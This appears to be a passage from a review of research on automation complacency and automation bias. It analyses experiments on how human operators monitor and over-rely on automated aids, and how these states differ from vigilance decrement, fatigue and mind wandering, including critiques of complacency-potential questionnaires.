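Bagheri and Jamieson repeated Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 flight-simulation experiment with 24 people and an eye-tracker, and later worked out an explicit standard for the simulation. The group whose automation had constantly high reliability caught the fewest failures and looked at the gauges significantly less than the groups with constantly low or variable reliability. This was direct evidence that people looked too little, which the 1993 experiment lacked. In 1993, however, people with constant reliability had detected failures poorly at both the high and low levels.

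To find out how much looking would have been enough, Bagheri and Jamieson gave each of the three tasks a penalty, which would range from 0 for someone who looked only at that task to 1 for someone who never looked at it. The penalty was the proportion of automation failures missed for the gauges, the proportion of time the target was outside its box for the joystick task, and the proportion of time the levels were outside their limits for the fuel task.

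To find out what happened in between, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at one task at set intervals, timed by a metronome, and measured the results. Assuming that each look took one second, or 60 looks a minute across the three tasks, they then calculated the division of looks that gave the lowest total penalty. This was a look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at the joystick task every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could keep this up, because people also had to look at the keyboard, so the researchers used it only for comparison.

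Each failure lasted ten seconds, so a person who looked every 4.3 seconds would have caught nearly all of them. Although an ideal monitor may miss failures in general, it would have missed hardly any in this task. Bagheri and Jamieson questioned why anyone would automate the gauges, since a person looking that often could have handled almost every fault by hand.

The group with constantly high reliability looked at the gauges less often than this standard requires, while the groups with variable reliability did not differ significantly from the standard. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because each group had only six people and the tests appear to have counted repeated blocks from the same person as separate observations.

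Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. According to the theory they cited, complacency should grow with long exposure to reliable automation. The group's looking became less efficient over the first three ten-minute blocks but then improved, and by the eighth block it was similar to that of the other groups.

But the improvement does not show that the group was not complacent, because they still looked too seldom for the first hour. It does give a reason to doubt the theory that they formed a fixed view of the automation early and never reconsidered it. Their detection rate also stayed below that of the other groups after they began looking more often, so the number of looks cannot be the whole explanation.

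Bagheri and Jamieson suggested another reason for the early neglect. The reliable automation left fewer failures to find, so people using it far more often looked and found nothing. If finding a failure encourages people to look again, those using the reliable automation had less encouragement.

The model gave almost the same schedule for both levels of reliability, which seems to contradict the claim that reliable systems should be checked less often. This happened because the model assigns a penalty of 1 for missing every failure in a block, whether there were two, as with the reliable system, or seven. Each failure of the reliable system therefore counts three and a half times as much. If every missed failure carried the same penalty, the best schedule would include fewer looks at the reliable system, as in the pump example. Bagheri and Jamieson had some grounds for weighting failures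 this way, because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important, but a different reading of that instruction would have produced a different standard.

Whether the same behaviour counts as complacent can depend on the standard chosen. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, people divided their attention roughly equally among displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. That is about right if what matters is the proportion of failures caught on each display. If every missed failure is equally serious, they were complacent about the least reliable display, which they should have checked more, and too sceptical of the most reliable one.

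### When a rough standard is enough

Moray and Inagaki's argument means that a missed failure alone is not enough to establish complacency. Researchers who claim complacency should also record where the person looked and explain what the person should have done, including whose costs they counted in setting that standard. Much of the earlier research did not meet this requirement. But researchers don't need to know the exact optimum to establish complacency if the person monitored less than any plausible optimum would require.

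The Royal Majesty, on which the NTSB found no deliberate cross-checking of the two receivers, is such a case. Suppose comparing the GPS with the Loran-C cost $1 of an officer's time and the GPS failed this way once in ten years of continuous sailing. Spreading the $7 million loss over the 34 hours of drift gives about $206,000 an hour, and the pump formula then gives a comparison about every 55 minutes. That figure relies on hindsight, because most such failures would do less harm. If only one in a hundred did that much harm and the rest did none, the interval would be about nine hours. These numbers are crude because the loss came all at once, but even a single careful comparison late in the voyage could have prevented it.

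The officers checked the GPS every hour, which would probably have been often enough to follow a slow drift if the GPS had been showing it. A standard for how often to check is useful only once someone has decided which source to check, and that decision cannot be derived from a theorem about signals.

We also can't tell from a low rate of checking why someone checks so rarely. The cause may lie in the equipment, as Lützhöft and Dekker argued about the Royal Majesty. The equipment's design affects *k*, which in the formula stands for the time and effort a check takes. Moving a receiver from behind the main console to the front would lower *k*, and an officer could then check it more often without being any more conscientious.

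## Complacency compared with vigilance decrement and fatigue

Someone who checks a machine too rarely may be complacent, but they may also be worn down by two hours at a screen, short of sleep, bored or thinking about something else. Incident reports seldom separate these states. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites an analysis of NASA's incident database in which 77 per cent of the cases that suggested over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. Either the two usually occur together or the reports contain too little detail to tell them apart.

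### Other reasons for missing a failure

The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer one watches for them. During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock whose pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps. Observers watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever the pointer made an occasional double step. Their detection fell most between the first half-hour and the second. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in attention research. They report that even highly trained lifeguards become markedly worse at surveillance within ten minutes.

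Psychologists disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. Some think that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, although this does not easily explain why a short break restores it so quickly. Others think that repetition makes people respond without thinking, or that they gradually lose control over competing thoughts. None of these theories requires the watcher to rely on a machine, and Mackworth's observers had no machine to do the job for them.

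Sharpe and Tyndall go further and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible, partly because attention rises and falls several times a second. Fluctuations that brief hardly matter when a fault lasts ten seconds. But if nobody can sustain unbroken attention for two hours, every operator would count as complacent under a monitoring standard that required it.

Fatigue is a reduced capacity for work caused by lack of sleep, the time of day or the work itself. Boredom is what people feel when they cannot engage in anything satisfying and blame their surroundings for it. Mind wandering is the drift of thought away from the task, sometimes by choice and sometimes without the person noticing.

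These states should respond differently to changes in the work:

- A vigilance decrement should grow with time on watch, even when watching is the only task, and a short break should reduce it. The operator's opinion of the equipment should make little difference, but very reliable equipment makes failures rare, and rare signals are harder to catch.
- Fatigue should grow with hours awake and with heavy work, affect manual work as well as monitoring, and last until the person has slept. The system's reliability should matter only through the amount of work it leaves.
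- Boredom and mind wandering should also grow with time, particularly if a reliable system leaves people little to do. Extra work should therefore reduce them, and a change of activity may help as much as a rest.
- Complacency should depend on how the machine has behaved so far and on what else the operator has to do. Extra work should make it worse. A break should not cure it, because the operator comes back with the same opinion of the machine.

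By these tests, a vigilance decrement alone cannot explain the 1993 results of Parasuraman and colleagues. People with constant automation and people with variable automation had been on watch equally long. The gap between the two groups also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which is when a vigilance decrement should be clearest.

In Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment, the students who slowed down during the session had no aid to be complacent about, so their slowing looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement.

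### A single failure in half an hour

The automation in the 1993 experiments failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than anyone would accept in a cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes.

One group did three flight-simulation tasks at the same time: tracking, fuel management and monitoring the engine gauges. Another group only monitored the gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. About half of the people with all three tasks detected the failure, and they did worse than people who monitored for engine malfunctions under manual control. Fewer of them detected it late in the session than early, and detection also fell late in the session on the simple vigilance task. The people who only monitored the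 gauges detected the failure equally well early and late.

The late drop among people with three tasks could be a vigilance decrement, since those who met the failure late had been watching for longer. It could also come from greater confidence in the automation, since they had seen it work faultlessly for longer. The drop fits both explanations because time on watch and trouble-free experience increase together when a system fails only once.

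Comparing the groups only partly explains the drop. The people who monitored only the gauges did not get worse, so monitoring them for half an hour was not enough to cause it. The other two tasks must have contributed, which suggests that they drew attention away from the gauges, as in the 1993 experiment. But if attention is a limited supply, two extra tasks could also have used it up sooner. The drop on the simple task also shows that a vigilance decrement can develop within 30 minutes.

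An experiment could separate the explanations by having some people work the gauges by hand for 20 minutes before the automation takes over. They would be as far into their watch as the others, but would have no experience of the automation's reliability. Alternatively, the experimenter could give people a short break before a late failure, which should restore their vigilance without changing their confidence in the automation.

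Neither a steady loss of vigilance nor a steady growth in confidence explains the late improvement in monitoring that Bagheri and Jamieson found, since either one should have prevented it.

### Tired operators who check more

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin reported in 2009 that fatigued operators sampled more information than alert ones. This suggests that complacency is not a form of tiredness, because if it were, tired operators should check least.

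In the Berlin group's experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault set off the alarm, a decision aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could verify by clicking on the relevant readings. Each student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake.

At night the students opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent during the day. They also spent about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, but only one of the 16 who received it at night did. The seven were not short of sleep, but they had checked less and less over the session as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses.

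Checking too little and being tired can each occur without the other. More sleep may make airline crews safer in many ways, but airlines should not expect it to cure complacency.

The students' extra care at night slowed their responses to a side task, which was to confirm a communication link whenever an icon appeared, so tiredness was not harmless. An alarm told them when to check the system, so the experiment does not show that tired people would keep a closer watch on one that fails silently. The students also knew that they had been up all night and that researchers were studying their performance, which may have encouraged them to be careful.

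In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether time of day would have this effect on people who had not been awake all night. They tested 49 people, some at five in the morning and others at five in the afternoon. The morning group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often. They also took more steps to verify the aid's first wrong diagnosis than they had taken to verify a correct one, while the afternoon group did not. This difference between the groups is tentative because the interaction between time of day and type of failure was not quite significant. The extra checking did not clearly help, since only 17 per cent of repair attempts after the wrong diagnosis were correct, with no significant difference between the groups.

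The participants also did a set of four simultaneous tasks at the other time of day. People tested in the morning did worse, noticing 64 per cent of the red warning lights, compared with 85 per cent in the afternoon. The gap appeared only when they also had to do a difficult tracking task. Participants generally treat monitoring the lights as the least important of these tasks.

Tired people seem to maintain their performance on what they regard as their main job and do worse at other tasks. Verifying the aid was part of the main job in the Berlin experiment, but the joystick and fuel tasks took priority in the 1993 experiment, so tired participants there might well have watched the gauges less. In a setting like that, fatigue and complacency would look alike to anyone who recorded only missed failures.

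### Thinking about something else

Complacency may lead to mind wandering: an operator who decides that the machine needs little watching starts thinking about other things. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian proposed this link in their review, but added that mind wandering could also lead to complacency. They describe a simulator study in which pilots preparing to land thought more about unrelated matters when the automation was doing more of the work and they were not interacting with it.

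To test the idea, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles (*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 2018). The autopilot chose the wrong side for 5 of 67 groups of obstacles on one day and 27 of 67 on another. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about what they had been thinking about and how much they trusted the system.

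People trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 2.9 for the less reliable one. But their minds did not wander more when they supervised it, and their trust ratings were unrelated to how often they reported mind-wandering. Their minds did wander more over time, with unrelated thoughts rising from 30 per cent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 per cent in the last ten.

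This counts against the view that trust in a reliable machine causes mind wandering, but it is a weak test of complacency. Participants caught roughly nine in ten of the autopilot's errors under both conditions, so they showed little complacency that could be linked to mind wandering. They also had to click a button twice for every group of obstacles to acknowledge what the autopilot was doing, which kept them involved. Even the better autopilot failed five times in under an hour, whereas professional operators may work for years without seeing a failure.

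When people reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils had been slightly smaller and they had blinked more often than when they were concentrating. The number of saccades (quick eye movements from one point to another) and how long their eyes rested on one spot did not differ.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) looked for eye movements that would distinguish disengagement (devoting less of one's mind to the task) from reduced vigilance. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each change it made followed a rule. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers assumed that longer waits would cause disengagement and that more time on the task would reduce vigilance.

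After longer waits, people responded more slowly. They had also made fewer saccades, and their gaze had paused less often but for longer. As the session went on, people blinked more often and for longer, their eyelids drooped slightly and their gaze paused for less time. The eyelid result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for people changing differently over time.

So participants' eyes responded differently to a long wait and to a long session. It is less clear whether these differences reflect disengagement and reduced vigilance, since nobody asked participants what they were thinking about. Their judgements did not become less accurate over the session and their responses did not slow down, so the usual sign of a vigilance decrement was missing. The analysis also excluded changes that participants did not respond to, so it would not have captured missed signals.

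The results on blinking also differ from those of the drone experiment, where people blinked more when their minds wandered. In the 2026 experiment, people blinked slightly less after long waits, when mind-wandering should have been most likely. The markers are also too weak for use in a cockpit. A statistical model that used them to predict whether a person's next response would be fast or slow was right at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

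Even perfect versions of these measures would not detect complacency. The participants who missed gauge faults in 1993 were busy with a joystick and fuel pumps, and they may have been wide awake and fully engaged. Eye tracking could reveal that they neglected the gauges, but it could miss mind wandering, because a person can look at the right gauge while thinking about something else.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

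The "out-of-the-loop problem" refers to the difficulties people have when they must step in after leaving control to automation. They may be slow to notice that something is wrong, fail to understand it or struggle to take over. Complacency mainly helps explain why they are slow to notice. Gouraud and colleagues also list loss of manual skill, a weaker sense of being in control and poor communication between the machine and its operator.

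An airliner crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile in France after its pilots selected the wrong units for their descent during the approach. The aircraft came down far more steeply than they expected. The units appeared on the selection button but not on the display. The crew may have checked too little, but a pilot who did check the display could still have misread it.

The Berlin experiment separates complacency from the wider problem more directly. Half of the students had an aid that carried out the whole repair once they approved it. When these students had to work without it again, they had considerably more trouble at night than during the day. But the students had checked the aid most carefully at night, so complacency does not explain why they found it so hard to take over.

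The table lists an observation that would help to identify each state.

| State | Main causes | Distinguishing observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation complacency | Competing work; automation that behaves consistently | The person looks at the automated task less than the standard requires while doing other work well, and a rest alone does not change this |
| Vigilance decrement | A long watch for rare signals | Detection falls with time even without automation, and recovers after a short break |
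| Fatigue | Lack of sleep, time of day, prolonged work | Manual work suffers too, especially low-priority tasks, and sleep restores it |
| Boredom | Too little satisfying activity | The person reports it, and more interesting work relieves it without rest |
| Mind wandering | Monotony, familiar work, time on task | When asked at random moments, the person reports unrelated thoughts, wherever their eyes were |
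| Out-of-the-loop problem | Any of the above, lost skill, poor feedback | The person has trouble understanding the fault or taking over even after an alarm has announced it |

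## Complacency as a personal tendency, and the scales that measure it

So far, complacency has meant something a person does on a particular occasion, such as neglecting the gauges while working a joystick. Some people may be more prone to this than others. If so, an airline could give those people extra training or keep them out of jobs that consist mostly of monitoring. Researchers call this tendency complacency potential, and since the early 1990s they have tried to measure it with questionnaires.

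Researchers do not all mean the same thing by complacency. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, treated it as an attitude to automation. In their view, overconfidence in machines leads to poor monitoring only when combined with another condition, such as a heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment. Their example is a pilot who grows complacent after skipping items on the takeoff checklist for years without trouble. The attitude does no harm until a skipped item fails at a busy moment.

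Parasuraman and Manzey used the term more narrowly in their 2010 review, for a tendency to pay too little attention to a particular system. In their model, this tendency depends on the system as well as the person, so a pilot could have a high potential for complacency about the autopilot and a low one about the fuel computer.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) give the broadest definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. They describe a general tendency, stronger in some people than in others, to be complacent across many situations.

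Only this last meaning makes complacency a personality trait, and it is the hardest of the three to meet. An attitude can change after one bad failure, and a tendency towards one system may not carry over to another. If complacency is a trait, people who neglect an autopilot should also tend to neglect a hospital monitor, and should still do so a year later.

### The 1993 scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale from 100 statements about the benefits and costs of automation, based partly on incident reports and existing questionnaires about computers. Four readers who knew the incident reports chose 20 of the statements. Four of the 20 were fillers, included to check that people were answering carefully, so only 16 count towards the score. This is why Gawron describes the scale as having 20 items, while Merritt and colleagues say it has 16. People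 rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so scores can run from 16 to 80. The 139 students who first completed the scale averaged about 58.

The statements are about everyday machines of the time. One is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others cover whether searching a library's card catalogue by hand is more reliable than using a computer, and whether the person would trust a video recorder's timer to record a programme needed for a class.

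Singh and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and found five groups. One reflected general attitudes to automation. They labelled the other four confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and proposed these as the components of complacency. These four groups contain 12 statements in total, with only two in the safety group. The published article printed just these 12, and Merritt and colleagues could not obtain the rest when they wanted to use the scale 26 years later.

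When Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 statements to 475 people, the answers fitted neither the four groups nor a single overall score. They also measured internal consistency, which is how closely answers to a set of statements go together, with 1 being perfect. Singh and colleagues had reported values between 0.82 and 0.95 for the four groups, but Merritt and colleagues found 0.71 for confidence and less than 0.4 for each of the others.

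Outdated technology may account for some of the drop, but the original figures were already doubtful. Singh and colleagues reported an internal consistency of 0.90 for the whole scale, yet their strongest factor explained only 19 per cent of the variation in people's answers. For a scale of 16 statements, that limits internal consistency to about 0.72, according to a standard formula called Armor's theta.

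The scores were at least stable. Forty-four of the students filled in the questionnaire again three months later, and their two scores correlated at 0.87.

Singh and colleagues interpreted high scores on the confidence statements as overconfidence, but a high score may also reflect justified confidence. One of those statements is that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, and a person who agrees with it may be right. None of the 12 published statements is about how often the person checks a machine.

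### Scores and missed failures

*Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh, 1993) compared scores on the scale with actual monitoring. Twenty-four nonpilots did the three flight-simulation tasks with automation whose reliability was either constant or variable. When the group was split at the median score, people with higher complacency potential detected fewer automation failures, but only within the high-scoring half (a correlation of −0.42).

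Each half of the 24-person sample had about 12 people. With so few, a correlation of −0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.80 to +0.20, so there may be no relationship. Looking at each half separately also created two opportunities for a correlation to appear by chance. Singh called the relationship modest, which seems to overstate the evidence.

Extraversion was unrelated to monitoring. People who reported feeling more energetic caught more failures at first when the automation was constant, but how energetic someone feels on a given day isn't really a trait.

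Better evidence for the scale comes from an experiment with 40 people at NASA's Langley Research Center, which Prinzel (2002) describes in *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*. People with high scores monitored worse than the others when the automation's reliability was constant, but not when it varied. This fits Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's expectation that the attitude would matter only under certain conditions.

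However, the high scorers' error on the joystick task was also almost twice as large, and they found the work more demanding. Someone complacent about the gauges should have more attention to spare for the joystick. People who do badly at both may just find it hard to do several things at once.

In the same experiment, according to Gawron, scores on the complacency scale also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday absent-mindedness, which asks, for example, how often people fail to notice signposts. It is not obvious why opinions about cash machines and medical scanners would correlate so strongly with absent-mindedness. If the correlation is real, the scale may have predicted missed failures because absent-minded people miss things, regardless of what they think of automation.

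In the master's thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) also concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. But the thesis examined the same three questionnaires and appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

There is contradictory evidence on whether boredom proneness, the tendency to become bored, is related to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey reported no association in their review. Prinzel reported that boredom proneness was related to both scores on the complacency scale and performance on the tasks. Gawron gives the correlation with the scale scores as 0.60. In *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots*, Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a large US airline and found that those more prone to boredom reported more complacent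 habits. The survey cannot settle the disagreement because nobody observed the pilots at work, and a pilot who is willing to admit to being easily bored may also be more willing to admit to skipping checks.

Complacency may depend on people's confidence in their own abilities as well as their confidence in the machine. In *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), Prinzel tested whether people who believed in their own monitoring ability were less complacent. Thirty people did the flight-simulation tasks and could hand the joystick task to the automation whenever they liked. The more confident half had lower complacency scores and generally performed better. But when the workload was high, they kept the joystick task and did worse than the others. An employer who selected operators for low complacency potential might end up with people who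 are reluctant to accept a machine's help when they need it.

### The 2019 revision

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that mention no particular technology. Many describe a busy person, because the researchers suspected that almost everyone would otherwise claim to monitor automation often. They recruited 500 people online, paid each 50 cents and kept the answers of 475.

The statements formed two groups of five. Merritt and colleagues called the first group "alleviating workload". It is about using automation to save effort, and includes "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The second group, "monitoring", includes "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." People's willingness to hand work to automation was only weakly related to their unwillingness to monitor it (the correlation was 0.14), so Merritt and colleagues recommended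 treating the two groups as separate scales.

The participants also completed the 12 surviving statements from 1993 and a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust machines. Finally, they imagined being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot in a jet full of passengers, and rated how often they would monitor the system, from never to constantly. The table shows the correlations.

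| Scale | Correlation with the 1993 scale | Correlation with tendency to trust machines | Correlation with stated monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 scale | – | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating workload (2019) | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring (2019) | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.38 |

The 1993 scale and the alleviating-workload scale both seem to measure much the same mixture of trust in machines and willingness to use them. Neither was related to how often people thought they would monitor. The monitoring scale is closer to what researchers now call complacency. It is only weakly related to trust, which fits the weak link between stated trust and monitoring found elsewhere.

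High scorers on the monitoring scale see less need to watch automation, so one would expect scores to correlate negatively with stated monitoring. The wording of the scale's statements implies that high scorers are more complacent, although Merritt and colleagues describe them as less complacent in one passage. The simple correlation is −0.38. The figure of −0.42, given as the correlation in their abstract, is a coefficient from a regression that also included the other scales.

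This −0.42 measures a different relationship from the −0.42 reported in 1993. The 2019 figure relates two sets of questionnaire answers from a study with no monitoring task, whereas the 1993 figure relates opinions about technology to the failures that about 12 people caught or missed.

### What an imagined situation can show

On the monitoring scale, people say whether they would watch automation carefully when busy, and in the imagined situations they say how often they would watch a particular system when busy. These questions are almost the same, so anyone who answers consistently will help to produce a correlation, whatever they would do in a real car. It is surprising that the correlation was not higher. People may have thought of ordinary devices when they answered the general statements and become more cautious when they imagined a jet full of passengers.

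Imagining a heavy workload also differs from having one, because a person filling in a questionnaire has no joystick or fuel pumps to attend to. Merritt and colleagues add that people become more averse to risk when the stakes are real, so they might monitor a real aircraft more than they expect.

People may also be poor judges of their own complacency. Prinzel describes a survey that asked more than 1,000 pilots to define the term, and highlights one definition, in which the pilot has "lost his guard without knowing it". A pilot who is unaware of his complacency could not report it on a questionnaire.

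Even if people answer the scale accurately, their answers don't show that they monitor too little. One of the 2019 statements is that it's usually unnecessary to pay much attention to automation while it is running. That is true of a thermostat, and the ideal engineer in the earlier pump example never checked the pump. The scale therefore can't distinguish a complacent person from one who is, in Moray's terms, eutactic and mostly uses reliable machines.

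### Whether complacency is a trait

Merritt and colleagues called for studies that compare their monitoring scale with eye movements or with how quickly people notice failures. Such studies still seem to be scarce, particularly with AI systems. Some later work has focused on the questionnaire instead. Radley, in *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, objected that general statements about automation can hide differences between technologies, and rewrote the 1993 statements for current devices. Radley expected that, among the 99 participating students, those who used the devices more would score higher. Only two of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about one. The study did not measure monitoring.

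Some evidence supports a general tendency. People's scores on the 1993 scale stayed much the same over three months. In the 2019 study, people who said they would watch one of the imagined systems closely tended to say the same about the others (the internal consistency of the five answers was 0.82). But these results show only that people have settled opinions about monitoring, or a settled way of answering questions about it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether complacency potential carries over from one technology to another.

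Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, describe a person's general tendency to trust as stable but less influential as the person gets to know a particular system. If complacency potential works the same way, a questionnaire would be least useful for the people airlines worry about most, those who have worked with one system for years.

The evidence does not yet justify calling complacency a personality trait. To show that it is one, researchers would need to have the same people supervise several unrelated systems, weeks apart, and record how often they looked at each. The same individuals among them would have to fall short of a reasonable standard every time while managing their other tasks well. Otherwise, absent-mindedness might again be the explanation. Until there is such evidence, employers have no good grounds for using either scale to choose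 operators. No questionnaire score has come close to predicting a difference in detection as large as the one Parasuraman and colleagues produced in 1993 by varying the automation's reliability.

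## Automation bias: the aid's output in place of one's own search

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA on cockpit decision aids, set out the idea of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter. They borrowed from research on heuristics and biases, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had begun in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a laborious judgement with an easier one. For example, people often judge how common a danger is by how easily they can think of cases. This usually works, but it also produces a bias, a regular error in which people overestimate dangers that are often in the news.

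Mosier and Skitka suggested that a computer's output can serve as a shortcut. A pilot who suspects an engine fault can read several instruments and work out what they mean together. If a computer already displays a diagnosis, the pilot can accept that instead. They described automation bias as the use of such output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This covers a pilot who never reads the other instruments and one who reads them without thinking about what they mean.

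### The wrong engine

The first founding experiment, which predates the chapter, was reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992). Airline crews in a simulator handled an engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic versions. The more automated version sensed which steps were complete and ticked them off automatically.

The electronic checklist advised crews to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75 per cent of crews with the self-ticking checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a paper one.

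These percentages probably rest on very few crews. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes what appears to be the same simulation, with twelve crews and three types of checklist. If the crews were divided evenly, each type had four, and the result was three of four crews against one of four. In that case, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide nearly half the time.

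The researchers also compared crews who worked from a checklist with crews who did the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory discouraged crews from gathering information, just as the more automated checklist did. A memorised drill also lets crews act without searching, so people may stop looking whenever they have a ready-made answer, whether or not it comes from a machine.

### A fire that was not there

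In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew modern airliners with computer screens in place of most dials. During simulated flights, the automation sometimes went wrong without any alert, and the pilots missed 55 per cent of these events. More experienced pilots missed more of them.

At one point, a message warned of an engine fire when the other signs of a fire were absent. Every pilot shut the engine down. Yet pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

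Shutting down the engine may still have been sensible, even on weak evidence, because an airliner can fly with one engine off but a real fire could destroy the aircraft. That does not explain why the pilots gave a different account of what evidence they needed. The experiment also had no group without the automated warning, so it cannot show how many pilots would have made the same mistake with older equipment.

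When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, 67 per cent remembered at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. An engine fire normally comes with several signs, and the pilots may have filled in the missing ones from what they knew about such fires.

It is unclear when the false memories arose. Pilots may have believed at the time that they had checked the message against other signs, in which case their mistake was partly one of perception. Or they may have acted on the message alone and later remembered signs that supported it. Either way, operators may honestly give an investigator a wrong account of what they checked. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty might have misremembered his comparison of the two receivers in this way.

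### What the students followed

Skitka's student experiment, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, had the comparison group that the pilot study lacked. For the six events that the aid failed to announce, the omission rate was about 41 per cent among students who had the aid and 3 per cent among those who did not. The 3 per cent rate is partly due to lenient scoring, because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

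The students with the aid also received six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six, or 65 per cent. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none. Afterwards, all the students correctly recalled that the gauges and other instruments were accurate, so they knew to believe the instruments over the aid if they looked at them.

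Students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so they could not make these commission errors and scored close to perfect on those six events by default. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, students with it gave about 83 correct responses and students without it gave about 72. On the 12 events where it failed, students with it gave about 6 and students without it about 12. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed.

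If the students had treated a worse aid the same way, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, because people might check a worse aid more carefully.

### Effort, authority and responsibility

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people let an aid's output replace their own search. The first, implied by the word "heuristic" in the definition, is that people want to save effort. Psychologists sometimes call people "cognitive misers" because they tend to give a decision no more thought than it seems to need.

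People may also see the machine as an authority whose answers are better than their own. Or they may feel that they share responsibility with it and so work less hard, as people often do in a group.

The student experiment offers some support for the last two explanations. Students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and so did those who believed it made them more accurate (0.59). Students who thought it often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them (−0.44). Skitka mistakenly reverses this last relationship when summarizing the results, writing that people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.

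The students answered these questions after the task, so the correlations cannot show whether their views of the aid came before the way they used it. Someone who had followed the aid throughout might have concluded afterward that it was in charge.

Attempts to change people's sense of responsibility had little effect. Making the professional pilots more accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. In a second student experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error did follow fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unannounced events, when there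 was no instruction to remind them to check.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The second student experiment is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but commission errors still fell by about a third, which is a useful reduction.

The three explanations do not fit the definition equally well. A person who saves effort skips the search or does it badly, but a person who treats the machine as an authority may search thoroughly, find contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, much as a junior doctor might defer to a senior one. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that in 2000 Skitka and colleagues favoured limited effort and attention as the explanation. Skitka and colleagues had found only a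 weak relationship between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. In their earlier work, where all the information was easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against the evidence.

This suggests that the aid's authority matters most when contrary evidence is easy to find, because someone who has already seen that evidence needs a reason to dismiss it other than the effort of looking.

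### Three meanings of the term

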